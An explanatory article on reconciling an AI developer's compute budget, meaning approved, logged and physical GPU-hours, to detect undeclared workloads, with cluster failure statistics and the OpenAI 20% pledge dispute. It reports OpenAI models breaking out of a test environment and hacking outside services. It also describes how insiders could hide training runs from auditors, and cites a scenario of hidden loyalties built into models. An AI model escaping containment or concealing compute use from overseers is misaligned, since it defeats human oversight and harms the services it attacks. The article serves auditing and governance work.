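# What reconciling an AI developer's compute budget can reveal: research slack, failed runs and shared capacity

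## What does it mean to reconcile a compute budget?

AI developers train and run their models on large collections of specialised chips, and the processing these chips supply is called compute. In bookkeeping, reconciling two accounts means comparing them and explaining the differences. A shop, for example, compares its ledger with its bank statement and finds a cheque that has not cleared yet. Reconciling a compute budget similarly means comparing the compute that a developer's management approved, the compute recorded in its logs, and the compute its hardware could have delivered, then asking why the three figures differ.

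Budgeted and actual compute use will nearly always differ, mostly for mundane reasons such as experiments ending early, machines breaking or priorities changing mid-month. It is hard to distinguish these reasons from more significant ones.

One reason to reconcile a compute budget is to manage compute better. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argues that standard accounts of compute would make it easier for executives to measure its use, distribute it between divisions and carry out due diligence. Another reason is security, because a few insiders could use a developer's chips for work that its board, other staff and regulators know nothing about.

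Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes the most alarming version of this worry. In its scenario, a chief executive who has replaced employees with obedient AI systems orders those systems to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of models. That generation passes the loyalty on to its successors, some of which end up in the armed forces. The scenario requires AI far more capable than any that existed at the time, as Forethought stresses, and a reader may think it unlikely. But even a sceptical reader has reason to check how the chips were used, because the same check could also help reveal a training run that a regulator has forbidden or a side project that the board never saw.

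As a partial remedy, Forethought recommends that AI projects share information about who is using their AI systems, for what, and with how much compute. If the full account is too sensitive to publish, it says projects should still give it to a significant number of employees, government officials, legislators from all major parties and expert bodies. Forethought also wants independent auditors to have enough access to confirm that the account is accurate.

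Checking that a developer's account of its compute is accurate is easier than checking that it is complete. Every line can be true while the account omits a project, and rereading the lines won't reveal the omission. To find it, an auditor needs a total from an independent source. Counting chips is a promising way to get one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, that AI chips are fairly specialised and take up a lot of room, whereas datasets and algorithms have a small physical footprint. An inspector can count the chips and multiply by 24 to get the total chip-hours available each day.

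Some misuse would take very little compute, which limits the whole approach. Forethought warns that any fine-tuning (further training of a finished model, usually on a small dataset) could produce a model that breaks its developer's rules, and that technical staff often fine-tune models in their research. A check on totals could easily miss one such job. Estimating how large a workload must be for a check to catch it requires a unit of measurement.

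### Chips, hours and operations

Suppose that a developer has 100,000 AI chips. A chip, in this sense, is a processor that does very many multiplications and additions at once. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs, and Nvidia's H100 is a well-known model. All the chips that the developer owns or rents make up its fleet. To keep the sums simple, every chip in this invented fleet is of the H100 class. (Real fleets mix generations, and analysts then state their size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same capacity.)

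A GPU-hour is one chip held for one hour, even if the program holding it is only waiting for data. A 30-day month has 720 hours, so the fleet offers 72 million GPU-hours a month. Baker and colleagues note that chip-hours are the industry's standard metric for billing, which also makes them a convenient unit for a check.

GPU-hours don't measure how much arithmetic the chips did. That is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with a fractional part. Developers and regulators state the size of a training run in FLOP. Each chip has a theoretical peak rate, which the example takes to be 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and real workloads fall short of it. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the rate at which the chip performs operations the model strictly needs, divided by that peak. Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) counts every operation the chip performs,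 including repeats. During training, chips often recalculate a result because fetching the stored copy from memory would be slower, so HFU tends to be higher than MFU.

Utilisation varies enormously. Baker and colleagues give a range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and the quality of the engineering, and they report that training commonly achieves an MFU of around 50%. The example assumes 40%. On that assumption 1% of the month is 720,000 GPU-hours, and

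720,000 GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 0.40 ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Share of the month | Chips for the whole month | GPU-hours | FLOP at 40% MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 72,000 | about 10²³ |
| 1% | 1,000 | 720,000 | about 10²⁴ |
| 10% | 10,000 | 7.2 million | about 10²⁵ |
| 100% | 100,000 | 72 million | about 10²⁶ |

The 2023 US executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a training run (*Governing Through the Cloud*, 2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the threshold is still useful for a sense of scale. The example developer would need its entire fleet for almost the entire month to reach it.

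The same monthly total of 720,000 GPU-hours could come from 1,000 chips running all month, 10,000 chips running for three days, or the whole fleet running for a little over seven hours. The table's FLOP figures are much less certain than its GPU-hour figures because they also depend on MFU and the chip's peak speed. If MFU halves, so does the FLOP figure. The peak is debatable too. In a side calculation about storage costs, Baker and colleagues use 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the H100, twice the figure above. Chip makers quote several peaks for one chip, depending partly on the number format.

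The approved budget is the compute that management assigns to a team or project for a period. To use it, a researcher submits a job, which is a program together with a request for chips to run it on. Software called the scheduler decides which job runs on which chips and when. Its usage log records who ran what, on how many chips and for how long. According to CSET, many large companies already have substantial internal systems for logging and viewing compute by project, so the records needed for a reconciliation often exist.

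*Governing Through the Cloud* uses the phrase "compute budget" differently, to mean the power of a rented cluster multiplied by the time that the customer has it. An approved budget is a management decision, so it can be larger or smaller than what the hardware can deliver. For example, management can approve 80 million GPU-hours of projects on a fleet that can deliver only 72 million if it expects some of the projects to fall through.

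### Two senses of compute accounting

Researchers on AI verification call the general idea compute accounting, but they have used the name for two different things.

In the older sense, a cloud company estimates how much compute one customer used. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes a theoretical method, which multiplies the peak performance of the customer's chips by the time they were available and by an assumed utilisation rate, and an empirical method, which uses hardware readings. The result is an upper bound on the compute used by any single workload the customer ran, which a regulator can compare with a threshold. Recent work on export controls still takes this approach. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose "compute provisioning audits", in which an auditor examines the computing capacity that cloud companies provide to their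 customers. They class the method as novel and rate its effectiveness as medium.

Baker and colleagues use a more demanding definition. A verifier establishes how much AI compute a party used, then checks that the party's declared uses account for a high fraction of it, ideally all of it. They distinguish this comparison of "sources of compute" and "uses of compute" from the older sense, which stopped at one estimate. If the declared uses cover enough of the total, there cannot have been any large undeclared use on the clusters in question.

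Reconciliation needs the newer sense, because an estimate in the older sense can be correct to the last GPU-hour without showing whether anybody had declared the work. The two senses are easy to confuse because both require the same meters and much the same multiplication.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) make a similar argument in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, and a verifier checks the registry, for instance by rerunning parts of the declared work. The data centre then has to show that the unverified chip-hours, added together, are too few for a violation, but it does not have to explain every hour. Scher and Thiergart concede that even this is non-trivial to argue for most ways of classifying what chips do.

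Both works are about agreements between states, and Baker and colleagues consider only uses of thousands of chips over several months. A board or domestic regulator investigating a single developer can demand records of approvals, logs and explanations from staff, which a foreign inspector could hardly count on getting. But the people who run the scheduler may be the ones with something to hide. *Governing Through the Cloud* rates cloud companies' billing records as very hard or impossible for customers to alter. A developer that owns its chips keeps its own usage log, so that protection doesn't apply.

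CSET remarked that there was no generally accepted standard for compute accounting, whereas firms accounting for money can rely on Generally Accepted Accounting Principles. Compute accounting still appears to lack such a standard in October 2026, although more guidance is now available. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) identified only two earlier sets of open guidelines, one from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents large AI companies, and one in a European Union draft. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has a report with a chapter on measuring training compute. The standards body ISO (2026) has published guidance on making the training of machine-learning models more efficient, which is related but does not substitute for an accounting standard.

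Even if the industry adopted one of these texts, it might not help much with a fleet. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* deals with the total for a project, and it would exclude activities that a developer undertakes only to reduce risks to society. That exclusion is reasonable where a high total brings legal duties, since it would be odd to penalise a company for its safety work. But a reconciliation has to include safety work, because that work uses chips and its hours would otherwise turn up as unexplained. So an auditor cannot simply add up project totals of this kind and subtract them from what the fleet could deliver.

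### The identity

What the auditor needs is an account in which every GPU-hour has exactly one place:

capacity = logged work + idle time + outages + unexplained residual

Capacity is the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the period. Logged work is the time the usage log shows a job holding a chip. Idle time is when a working chip had no job, and outage time is when a chip was broken or under repair. The unexplained residual is the capacity left after subtracting these three.

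An invented month for the example developer might look like this.

| | Million GPU-hours | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 72.00 | 100% |
| Logged work | 61.20 | 85% |
| Idle time | 6.48 | 9% |
| Outages | 3.60 | 5% |
| Unexplained residual | 0.72 | 1% |

The equation holds by definition, since the residual is whatever makes it hold. The check is therefore only as good as the independence of the other entries. If the developer calculates idle time by subtracting logged work and outages from capacity, the residual is zero every month, whatever the chips were doing, and the reconciliation is worthless. Idle time needs separate evidence, such as electricity readings that show the chips at rest. There are several competing technical answers to how good such evidence can be.

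The capacity figure deserves the same suspicion, because it comes from a list of chips that may be incomplete. Reconciliation takes that list as given, so it doesn't count a cluster that is missing from it, perhaps because someone rented the cluster through another company. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden clusters as a separate task from accounting for the use of known ones, with its own methods, such as tracing chips from the factory onwards.

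Without a standard, it is also unclear how to classify some hours. If a job crashes and its chips wait two hours while an engineer restarts it, those hours could count as logged work, idle time or an outage. Any of these is fine if the developer uses it consistently. If two divisions choose differently, some hours will be counted twice and others not at all, and a good deal of the residual will come from inconsistent bookkeeping.

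The approved budget is not part of the identity. It belongs to a different comparison, and people easily confuse the two, so it helps to name them separately.

Budget variance is the difference between approved and logged compute. Suppose management approved 66 million GPU-hours for the month in the table. The log shows 61.2 million, so the variance is 4.8 million. This measures how closely people kept to the plan. It does not mean that 4.8 million GPU-hours went missing, because unused budget is not consumed compute.

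The unexplained residual is the gap between the logged GPU-hours and the fleet's physical capacity, after allowing for idle time and outages. In the example it is 0.72 million GPU-hours. Chips may have run without being recorded, a meter may have been wrong, or part of the log may have been lost. The size of the residual does not depend on how closely the developer kept to its budget, so a developer could hit its budget exactly and still have a large residual.

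### Where an undeclared workload would sit

An undeclared workload is work whose existence or true purpose is missing from the records that overseers see. This definition is a little wider than that of Baker and colleagues, who call work undeclared only if nobody reported it and treat false reports as a separate problem. For an overseer inside or near the company, the two belong together because an insider can choose between leaving work unreported and reporting it falsely. A workload of 720,000 GPU-hours, 1% of the month's total, could be in any of three places.

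| Where it sits | Approved against logged | Logged against capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Not logged | No trace | Adds to the residual, unless it passes for idle time or an outage |
| Logged but never approved | Visible job by job, easily lost in the total | No trace |
| Approved under a false purpose | No trace | No trace |

Some work is **not logged** because someone starts a program without going through the scheduler or deletes the entry afterwards. The identity is meant to catch this case. The whole residual in the example month could be such a workload, but it could also be measurement error, and we can't tell which from its size. A careful insider would try to keep the hours out of the residual, perhaps by marking 1,000 chips as awaiting repair for the month so that their time is counted under outages. Those 720,000 false GPU-hours would be a fifth of the 3.6 million recorded as outages,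 which an auditor might notice if she knew what a normal month looked like. She would do better to go and check whether the chips were drawing power.

A job can run through the scheduler in the ordinary way and be logged accurately even though no one with authority approved it. Comparing the log with physical capacity won't reveal such a job, because its hours are all accounted for. Comparing the log with approvals will, provided that somebody matches the two job by job. Comparing only the totals can mislead. Suppose 720,000 of the 61.2 million logged GPU-hours had no approval. The approved projects then used only 60.48 million, which is 5.52 million less than their budgets. Including the unapproved work reduces the apparent shortfall to 4.8 million, so the developer looks closer to its plan than it was.

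**Compute can be approved under a false purpose.** Management might approve 720,000 GPU-hours for experiments on data quality, and the team might use them to train something else. The approval, log and hardware all agree, so neither comparison shows a discrepancy. In a subtler case, a job holds 10,000 chips for the month, does its declared work on the equivalent of 9,000, and uses the rest for something its owners did not mention. Every GPU-hour is still accounted for. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether the declared work appears unnecessarily slow for the chips it had, but a verifier would need to know how fast the work should have gone.

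Otherwise the overseer has to compare what the job did with what the approval allowed. How easy this is depends largely on how the approval was worded. If it covers training a named model on a named dataset, a job that trains a different model is clearly outside it. If it covers 720,000 GPU-hours of exploratory research, it is hard to say what kind of job would fall outside it.

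## Why do approved research budgets differ from what is run?

Research is hard to budget for because what researchers do next depends on their results. A researcher testing a new training method may find on the second day that it doesn't work and need no more chips, or find that it works well and want ten times as many. Developers therefore plan some research compute in detail and leave the rest open.

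The detailed plans are for large named runs. Management approves the training of a particular model, on a particular dataset, with a set number of chips and a start date. The GPU-hours follow from the size of the run. Suppose the example developer plans a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and expects an MFU of 40%:

5 × 10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 0.40 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 3.5 million GPU-hours.

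With 10,000 chips, that takes a little under 15 days. If the MFU turns out to be 35%, the run needs about 4.0 million GPU-hours and nearly 17 days. The developer is then half a million GPU-hours over budget, but an auditor can measure how fast the run went to check whether the lower MFU explains the overrun.

An exploratory grant has no such calculation behind it. A team might receive the same 3.5 million GPU-hours to look for better ways of teaching models to reason, and choose its jobs as it goes. Compute that management approves without a specified job is called research slack, though despite the name, the chips may be busy all month. The developer leaves the jobs open because nobody can list them in advance, and because getting a small experiment approved could take longer than running it. An auditor can therefore treat the 3.5 million only as a ceiling, not as an estimate of how much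 the team should have used.

### How OpenAI divides its chips

OpenAI combines the two methods, according to an interview its chief research officer, Mark Chen, gave to the podcast Latent Space, *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026). The company gives large blocks of compute to its big bets, of which each research organisation has perhaps three to five. Managers also get flexible pools, which they can use for ideas they believe in or to "fudge with the allocations that we prescribe".

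A manager who uses that last permission to top up a big project from her flexible pool is doing what her employer expects, but the project will exceed its approved figure. An auditor who doesn't know about the permission would mistake the top-up for an overrun.

OpenAI also redivides its compute often. In 2024 it reassessed budgets every quarter, according to the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). Between quarterly meetings, researchers could ask for extra capacity, called "flex" compute internally, to start new projects. The pace may have quickened since then. Chen's interviewer said he had heard that OpenAI goes through about 300 research projects every one to two months, and Chen answered without confirming or disputing the figure.

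The variance depends on the length of the period over which it is measured. Suppose a team has a budget of 9 million GPU-hours for a quarter and uses 1 million in the first month, 2 million in the second and 6 million in the third. It has used exactly its budget, but an auditor who reconciles monthly and expects a third of the budget to be used each month will record the team as 2 million under, then 1 million under, then 3 million over.

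A shortage of compute probably distorts the figures too. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told taekim that OpenAI had been short of compute for many years and that its most intense internal conversations were about allocating it. A team in that position has good reason to ask for more than it expects to need. If it fears losing whatever it leaves unused, it also has reason to fill the last week of the quarter with experiments of doubtful value. Its variance would then be close to zero, but more because of office politics than accurate planning. All these accounts concern OpenAI, and other developers may do things differently.

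### How much research lies outside the final runs

Developers rarely publish how they allocate their compute, so the size of research slack is hard to establish. The nearest public evidence is about spending and comes from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. The paper estimates how much of three companies' research and development compute went to final training runs, the runs that produced released models.

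| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies that listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and disclosed their compute spending in the process. The OpenAI figures come from an earlier Epoch estimate. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending to the models it released one quarter later, because a developer pays for the compute some months before the public sees the model. They then took an estimate of the FLOP in each model's training and converted it to dollars:

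cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × MFU × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour.

Denain and Wu assumed an MFU of 15% to 35% for most training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour for all of it. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $1.2 million at the highest MFU and lowest price, and about $5.6 million at the lowest MFU and highest price. To see how the uncertainties combine, they drew 50,000 random sets of values. Each draw applied one price and one set of utilisation assumptions to all the models, so errors in these did not average out across models.

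Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results on tasks it attempts. The main text gives an assumed MFU of 5% to 20% for this training, but the appendix gives 1% to 10%. Halving the MFU doubles the estimated cost, so the discrepancy could matter for models that had a lot of reinforcement learning.

Denain and Wu say the error bars on all three shares are wide. They print an interval only for MiniMax without its Hailuo video models. Excluding Hailuo lowers MiniMax's median share from 22.6% to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%, so Hailuo accounts for most of MiniMax's apparent difference from the other two companies. They note that the 12.2% is too low, because they removed Hailuo's training from the final runs but left its research in the total. Z.ai's 12.3% may be too high, since the company disclosed what it paid outside suppliers for compute but not what it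 spent on its own hardware. The ranking of the three companies could easily be wrong, but the conclusion that final runs took a minority of the spending looks much safer.

These are shares of money, and the shares of FLOP are probably different. Engineers tune a final run to keep the chips busy, whereas experiments involve waiting, debugging and failed jobs. Suppose that final runs take 10% of the spending at an MFU of 40%, and everything else takes 90% at an MFU of 20%. Then final runs perform

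(0.10 × 0.40) ÷ (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 18%

of the FLOP. For reconciliation the money is actually the more useful measure. If every GPU-hour costs the same, a share of spending is also a share of GPU-hours.

The other 77% to 90% is an upper limit on research slack, and the true figure may be far lower, because much of the work that Denain and Wu include in it can be planned down to the individual job. Scaling experiments, for example, often train a series of small models, at sizes chosen beforehand, to predict how a large one will behave. Generating synthetic data (training examples that another model writes) can also be routine. Even a large named run falls within this share if the model disappoints and the developer never releases it.

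In the example month, management approved 66 million GPU-hours. Suppose 40 million of these were for research and the rest for serving customers. At Denain and Wu's shares, final runs would take 3.8 to 9.0 million in an average month, leaving 31 to 36 million for other research. If management approved a third of that remainder without naming the jobs, research slack would be 10 to 12 million GPU-hours. An undeclared workload of 720,000 GPU-hours would be about 6% or 7% of that slack.

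### The 20% pledge

People can also disagree about how much compute a budget promised. The dispute over OpenAI's best-known compute commitment, for example, is almost entirely about definitions.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), contains two versions of a pledge of computing power. The opening lines introduce the team and promise 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" to "this effort". Further down, OpenAI promises "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to solving superintelligence alignment. In that later passage, it calls the team its chief research bet but expects many other teams to contribute.

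OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Kahn then reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that it had never received close to the compute it was promised. They said OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly refused its requests for chips, including requests for flex compute. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew's summary of a later New Yorker investigation, the team got around 1% to 2%, and on the oldest hardware.

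OpenAI replied to the criticism in a 2024 letter to US senators, writing that it had committed at least 20% of the compute it had secured to AI safety over several years. It said it had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company, not a specific team. The announcement partly supports this, since it said that many teams would contribute. But the letter also widened the purpose from superintelligence alignment to AI safety in general. The announcement had distinguished the two, describing the new team's work as additional to existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. The 20% is much easier to reach if all of the company's safety work counts towards it.

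The period was just as unclear. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

To see how much this matters, suppose the example developer made the same pledge when it had 100,000 chips and its fleet then doubled every year, to 200,000, 400,000 and 800,000. The growth rate is illustrative and is not an estimate of OpenAI's. A chip-year is one chip for one year. The table gives the number of chips set aside each year, with the share of that year's fleet in brackets.

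| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total chip-years | Share of four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of each year's fleet | 20,000 (20%) | 40,000 (20%) | 80,000 (20%) | 160,000 (20%) | 300,000 | 20% |
| 20% of the original fleet, every year | 20,000 (20%) | 20,000 (10%) | 20,000 (5%) | 20,000 (2.5%) | 80,000 | 5.3% |
| 20% of one year of the original fleet, spread evenly | 5,000 (5%) | 5,000 (2.5%) | 5,000 (1.3%) | 5,000 (0.6%) | 20,000 | 1.3% |
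| The same total, mostly in the last year | 1,000 (1%) | 1,000 (0.5%) | 1,000 (0.3%) | 17,000 (2.1%) | 20,000 | 1.3% |

Under the most generous reading, OpenAI committed fifteen times as much compute as under the least generous. The words "secured to date" rule out the most generous reading, though a casual reader could easily adopt it. The other three are arguable. A team that received 1% in its first year would have a serious grievance if OpenAI meant 20% of the original fleet every year, but would be on schedule if OpenAI meant to provide most of the compute at the end. In that case, nobody could prove a breach before July 2027.

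Even the 1% to 2% figure is ambiguous, because it could be a share of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023 or of the larger amount it had later. If it is a share of chips, and those chips are older and slower than average, their share of computing capacity is smaller. For example, 2% of the chips, each a third as fast as the average, would supply about 0.7% of the capacity.

The team's figure and OpenAI's claim could both be true, since the figure covers about 25 people and the claim covers safety work across the company. Testing the claim would require a log that marks each job as safety work or not, under a definition fixed beforehand. This doesn't excuse OpenAI, which wrote the pledge and could have defined its terms. The team's repeated failure to get chips is also hard to reconcile with the tone of the announcement. But even with the complete usage log, an auditor would have to choose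 an interpretation of the pledge before calculating the variance between pledged and actual compute.

### Changes of plan in the middle of a period

Even a clear budget can go out of date within weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI was also worried at the time about the hacking abilities of Astra, a model it had not yet released.

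OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, while it tightened the security of its research systems. It held back its largest planned run of this kind for longer, restarting it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. If OpenAI still set its budgets by calendar quarter, it decided both to stop and to restart within a single budget period.

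Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also stopped some use of its most capable models in research clusters, where the work could execute code or reach the internet. It assessed workloads one by one before letting them resume. In mid-August, engineers had yet to move many Astra workloads to more secure systems.

Developers also add work after setting a budget. OpenAI extended its automatic monitoring of what its models were doing, which added an estimated 20% to the compute used for the monitored inference (running trained models). If the example developer did the same for 5 million GPU-hours of inference a month, and GPU-hours rose in proportion, it would need another 1 million GPU-hours that its original budget had left out. This legitimate addition would be larger than the whole unexplained residual in the example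 month.

News coverage identifies some of the work that could have used the chips freed by the pause. Fortune reports that other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI also carried on with smaller training runs and gave priority to moving safety and alignment work to the secured systems. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), published by TIME, reported that the company had shifted resources towards safety, but "resources" could mean staff, chips or both. To find out how many GPU-hours each use received, an auditor would need the scheduler's log for those weeks.

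Suppose the example developer's 66 million approved GPU-hours include 14.4 million for a run on 20,000 chips, and management pauses that run for 14 days. The pause frees 20,000 × 24 × 14 = 6.72 million GPU-hours. The freed chips either sit idle or go to other teams, and all other work goes as planned.

| Million GPU-hours | Approved | Logged, if the chips stand idle | Logged, if other teams use them |
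|---|---|---|---|
| Paused run | 14.40 | 7.68 | 7.68 |
| All other work | 51.60 | 51.60 | 58.32 |
| Total | 66.00 | 59.28 | 66.00 |
| Total variance | | 6.72 | 0 |

If the chips stand idle, the variance is large, but the pause explains all of it. If other teams use them, the total variance is zero, even though those teams have run 6.72 million GPU-hours beyond their original budgets, probably at short notice and with less paperwork than usual. An undeclared workload of 720,000 GPU-hours would make up only about 11% of that amount.

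Spending records wouldn't help much here, because a developer that owns its chips, or has reserved them for the year, pays nearly the same whether they are training a model or idle.

Management should probably revise the budget to reflect the pause, since comparing the log with a plan that everyone has abandoned is pointless. But if somebody adjusts each team's approved figure at the end of the month to match what the team used, every variance disappears. An auditor can guard against this by keeping the original budget and each dated revision, then comparing the log with the version in force when each job started.

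### When the budget is an amount without a job

Dated revisions don't show how teams use exploratory grants. If teams are granted 12 million GPU-hours, the upper estimate of research slack given earlier, and log exactly that amount, their variance is zero even if 720,000 of those GPU-hours trained a model the board doesn't know about.

Suppose instead that the teams used 10.5 million. They may have dropped an unpromising idea early, or lost some jobs to faulty machines. The auditor can't tell from the unused 1.5 million what the 10.5 million was used for, and some of it could still have gone to the undeclared model. A small variance is no more reassuring than a large one here, because management never predicted how much the teams would need.

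The ceiling is still useful. If the teams log 14 million GPU-hours against a grant of 12 million, the auditor can ask who allowed the extra 2 million and when. She can also check whether the people running jobs under the grant belong to the teams that received it. A fixed limit also constrains an insider who controls only a small grant, since he can't divert more than the grant contains without asking for more or taking it from somebody else.

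An insider with a large grant has a much easier time. If the grant is vague enough, it may actually cover his compute job, so he wouldn't need to lie in a budget request.

The auditor could look for jobs that seem unusual, such as a single job of 720,000 GPU-hours in a grant normally used for hundreds of small ones. But a promising idea produces the same pattern, because researchers who test it successfully on a small model want to try it on a large one. To tell the two apart, she would have to find out what the job was training.

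## How much compute goes to failed, cancelled and interrupted jobs?

The scheduler's log records who ran each job and how it ended. An auditor might hope to use the endings to separate useful compute from waste, and then check that the waste was genuine. One difficulty is the amount there would be to check. Researchers have published findings from the logs of several AI clusters, and in at least three, completed jobs used less than half of the chip time.

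### How a job can end

Schedulers use different terms, but most jobs end in one of five states. A completed job ran its program to the end. A failed job stopped because of an error in the program or the machines. A cancelled job ended because someone stopped it. A timed-out job reached its time limit. A preempted job lost its chips to a higher-priority job and usually resumes later.

Companies apply these states differently. *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) studied four clusters at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. It counted timeouts and machine crashes as failures because both were rare. SenseTime's scheduler did not preempt jobs. Microsoft's scheduler did, and *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) lists preemption as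 one reason for failure. Preemption caused only 147 of nearly 40,000 failures, but those 147 accounted for almost 5% of the GPU time that jobs had used before failing.

A job that loses its chips can still keep most of its work, because the training program regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model and whatever else the program needs to continue. When the job restarts, it loads the latest checkpoint and repeats everything it had done since. Suppose a run on 10,000 chips saves a checkpoint at noon, one chip fails at 12:20, and the run restarts at 12:30. By 12:50 the model is back where it was at 12:20. That one failure used about 3,300 GPU-hours for the 20 minutes of repeated work and about 1,700 for the ten-minute wait.

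Checkpoints also remain after a job ends, so if a researcher had cancelled this run at 12:20 instead, she would still have the version of the model saved at noon.

### What the cluster logs show

The most recent of these logs comes from a cluster of 800 H100 GPUs run by SAKURA internet, a Japanese hosting company. In *SAKURAONE*, Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026) describe how a single project used the cluster between December 2024 and March 2025 to adapt two existing language models for medical work. They calculated each job's GPU time by multiplying the number of GPUs it held by how long it held them, including idle time. Cancelled jobs accounted for 73.5% of total GPU time. Failed jobs made up 16.9% of all jobs but accounted for only 0.3% of GPU time, which suggests that most of them failed soon after starting.

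An older log from Shanghai AI Laboratory has a similar pattern. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers two clusters with a total of 4,704 A100 GPUs from March to August 2023. It combines scheduler records, hardware readings taken every 15 seconds and the programs' error messages. Completed jobs used 20% to 30% of GPU resources, cancelled jobs over 60%, and failed jobs about 10%, although users cancelled only about 7% of jobs and about 40% failed.

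Two logs from before the boom in large language models are useful mainly as history. Jeon and colleagues analysed 96,260 jobs run from October to December 2017 on Philly, a Microsoft service with thousands of GPUs. Completed jobs used 44.5% of GPU time, cancelled jobs 37.7% and failed jobs 17.8%. Hu and colleagues reported that failed jobs used 9.3% of GPU time between April and September 2020 on Helios, a group of SenseTime clusters with 6,416 GPUs.

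Hu and colleagues report that failed jobs used over a third of Philly's GPU time, about twice the share in Microsoft's analysis by Jeon and colleagues. Their version of the log had about 103,000 jobs, 7% more than Microsoft's, but the extra jobs would have to be extraordinarily large to double the share. In Microsoft's count, cancelled jobs used over a third of the time, so the two teams may have classified jobs differently, or one may have confused two categories. Microsoft's figure is probably better because it comes from people who ran the cluster. Still, the discrepancy is discouraging for an auditor, because both teams were competent and worked from nearly the same log.

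The example developer logged 61.2 million GPU-hours in its month. The table applies the published shares to that figure.

| Log | Cancelled | Failed | Cancelled, million GPU-hours | Failed, million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAKURAONE, 2024–25 | 73.5% | 0.3% | 45.0 | 0.2 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2023 | over 60% | about 10% | over 36.7 | about 6.1 |
| Philly, 2017 | 37.7% | 17.8% | 23.1 | 10.9 |

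The GPU-hours for cancelled jobs are probably too high, because the example developer also uses its chips to serve customers, which none of the three logs covers. Even so, under any of these patterns, cancelled jobs would use far more compute than the example's unexplained residual of 720,000 GPU-hours.

### Why the figures differ so much

Philly's share of failed time is about sixty times SAKURAONE's, but this doesn't mean that SAKURAONE's users were sixty times more careful.

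The amount of compute lost to failed jobs depends on which jobs fail and when. A spelling mistake in a program usually stops it within a minute, whereas a hardware fault can stop a job that has held hundreds of GPUs for a day. At Shanghai AI Laboratory, infrastructure faults were only 11% of failures but took over 82% of the GPU time lost to failed jobs. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* records 620 failures from one common programming mistake, which together took 0.06% of that time, and 54 failures in the links between GPUs, which took 30%. Because a few dozen failures can account for so much of the loss, the share of compute that goes to failed jobs could easily change from one quarter to the next.

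Some failures also end up in the log as cancellations. The Shanghai clusters had jobs that stalled without an error message and held their chips until a user noticed and cancelled them. Konishi and colleagues warn that users at SAKURAONE also ended some faulty jobs by hand, so the 0.3% understates the chip time lost to faults. Philly's scheduler automatically retried failed jobs a fixed number of times, so a job with a persistent error could use chip time repeatedly before the log marked it as unsuccessful.

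The largest share of cancelled time probably comes from researchers deliberately stopping jobs early. They can't easily know in advance how long a model needs to train, so they set the maximum number of training steps too high and watch the results as the job runs. They stop the job when the model has stopped improving or is clearly not going to work, so even successful runs end as cancelled jobs.

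Cancellation matters most for large jobs, which take most of the chip time. In Helios, users cancelled roughly 70% of jobs with 64 or more GPUs, and fewer than a quarter of jobs that size completed. At SAKURAONE, jobs on at least 17 machines (136 GPUs) made up 3.3% of jobs but took 73.3% of GPU time. A cluster that mostly trains large language models is therefore likely to spend a lot of its GPU time on jobs that users cancel, and Philly, where the average job had fewer than two GPUs, is likely to spend less.

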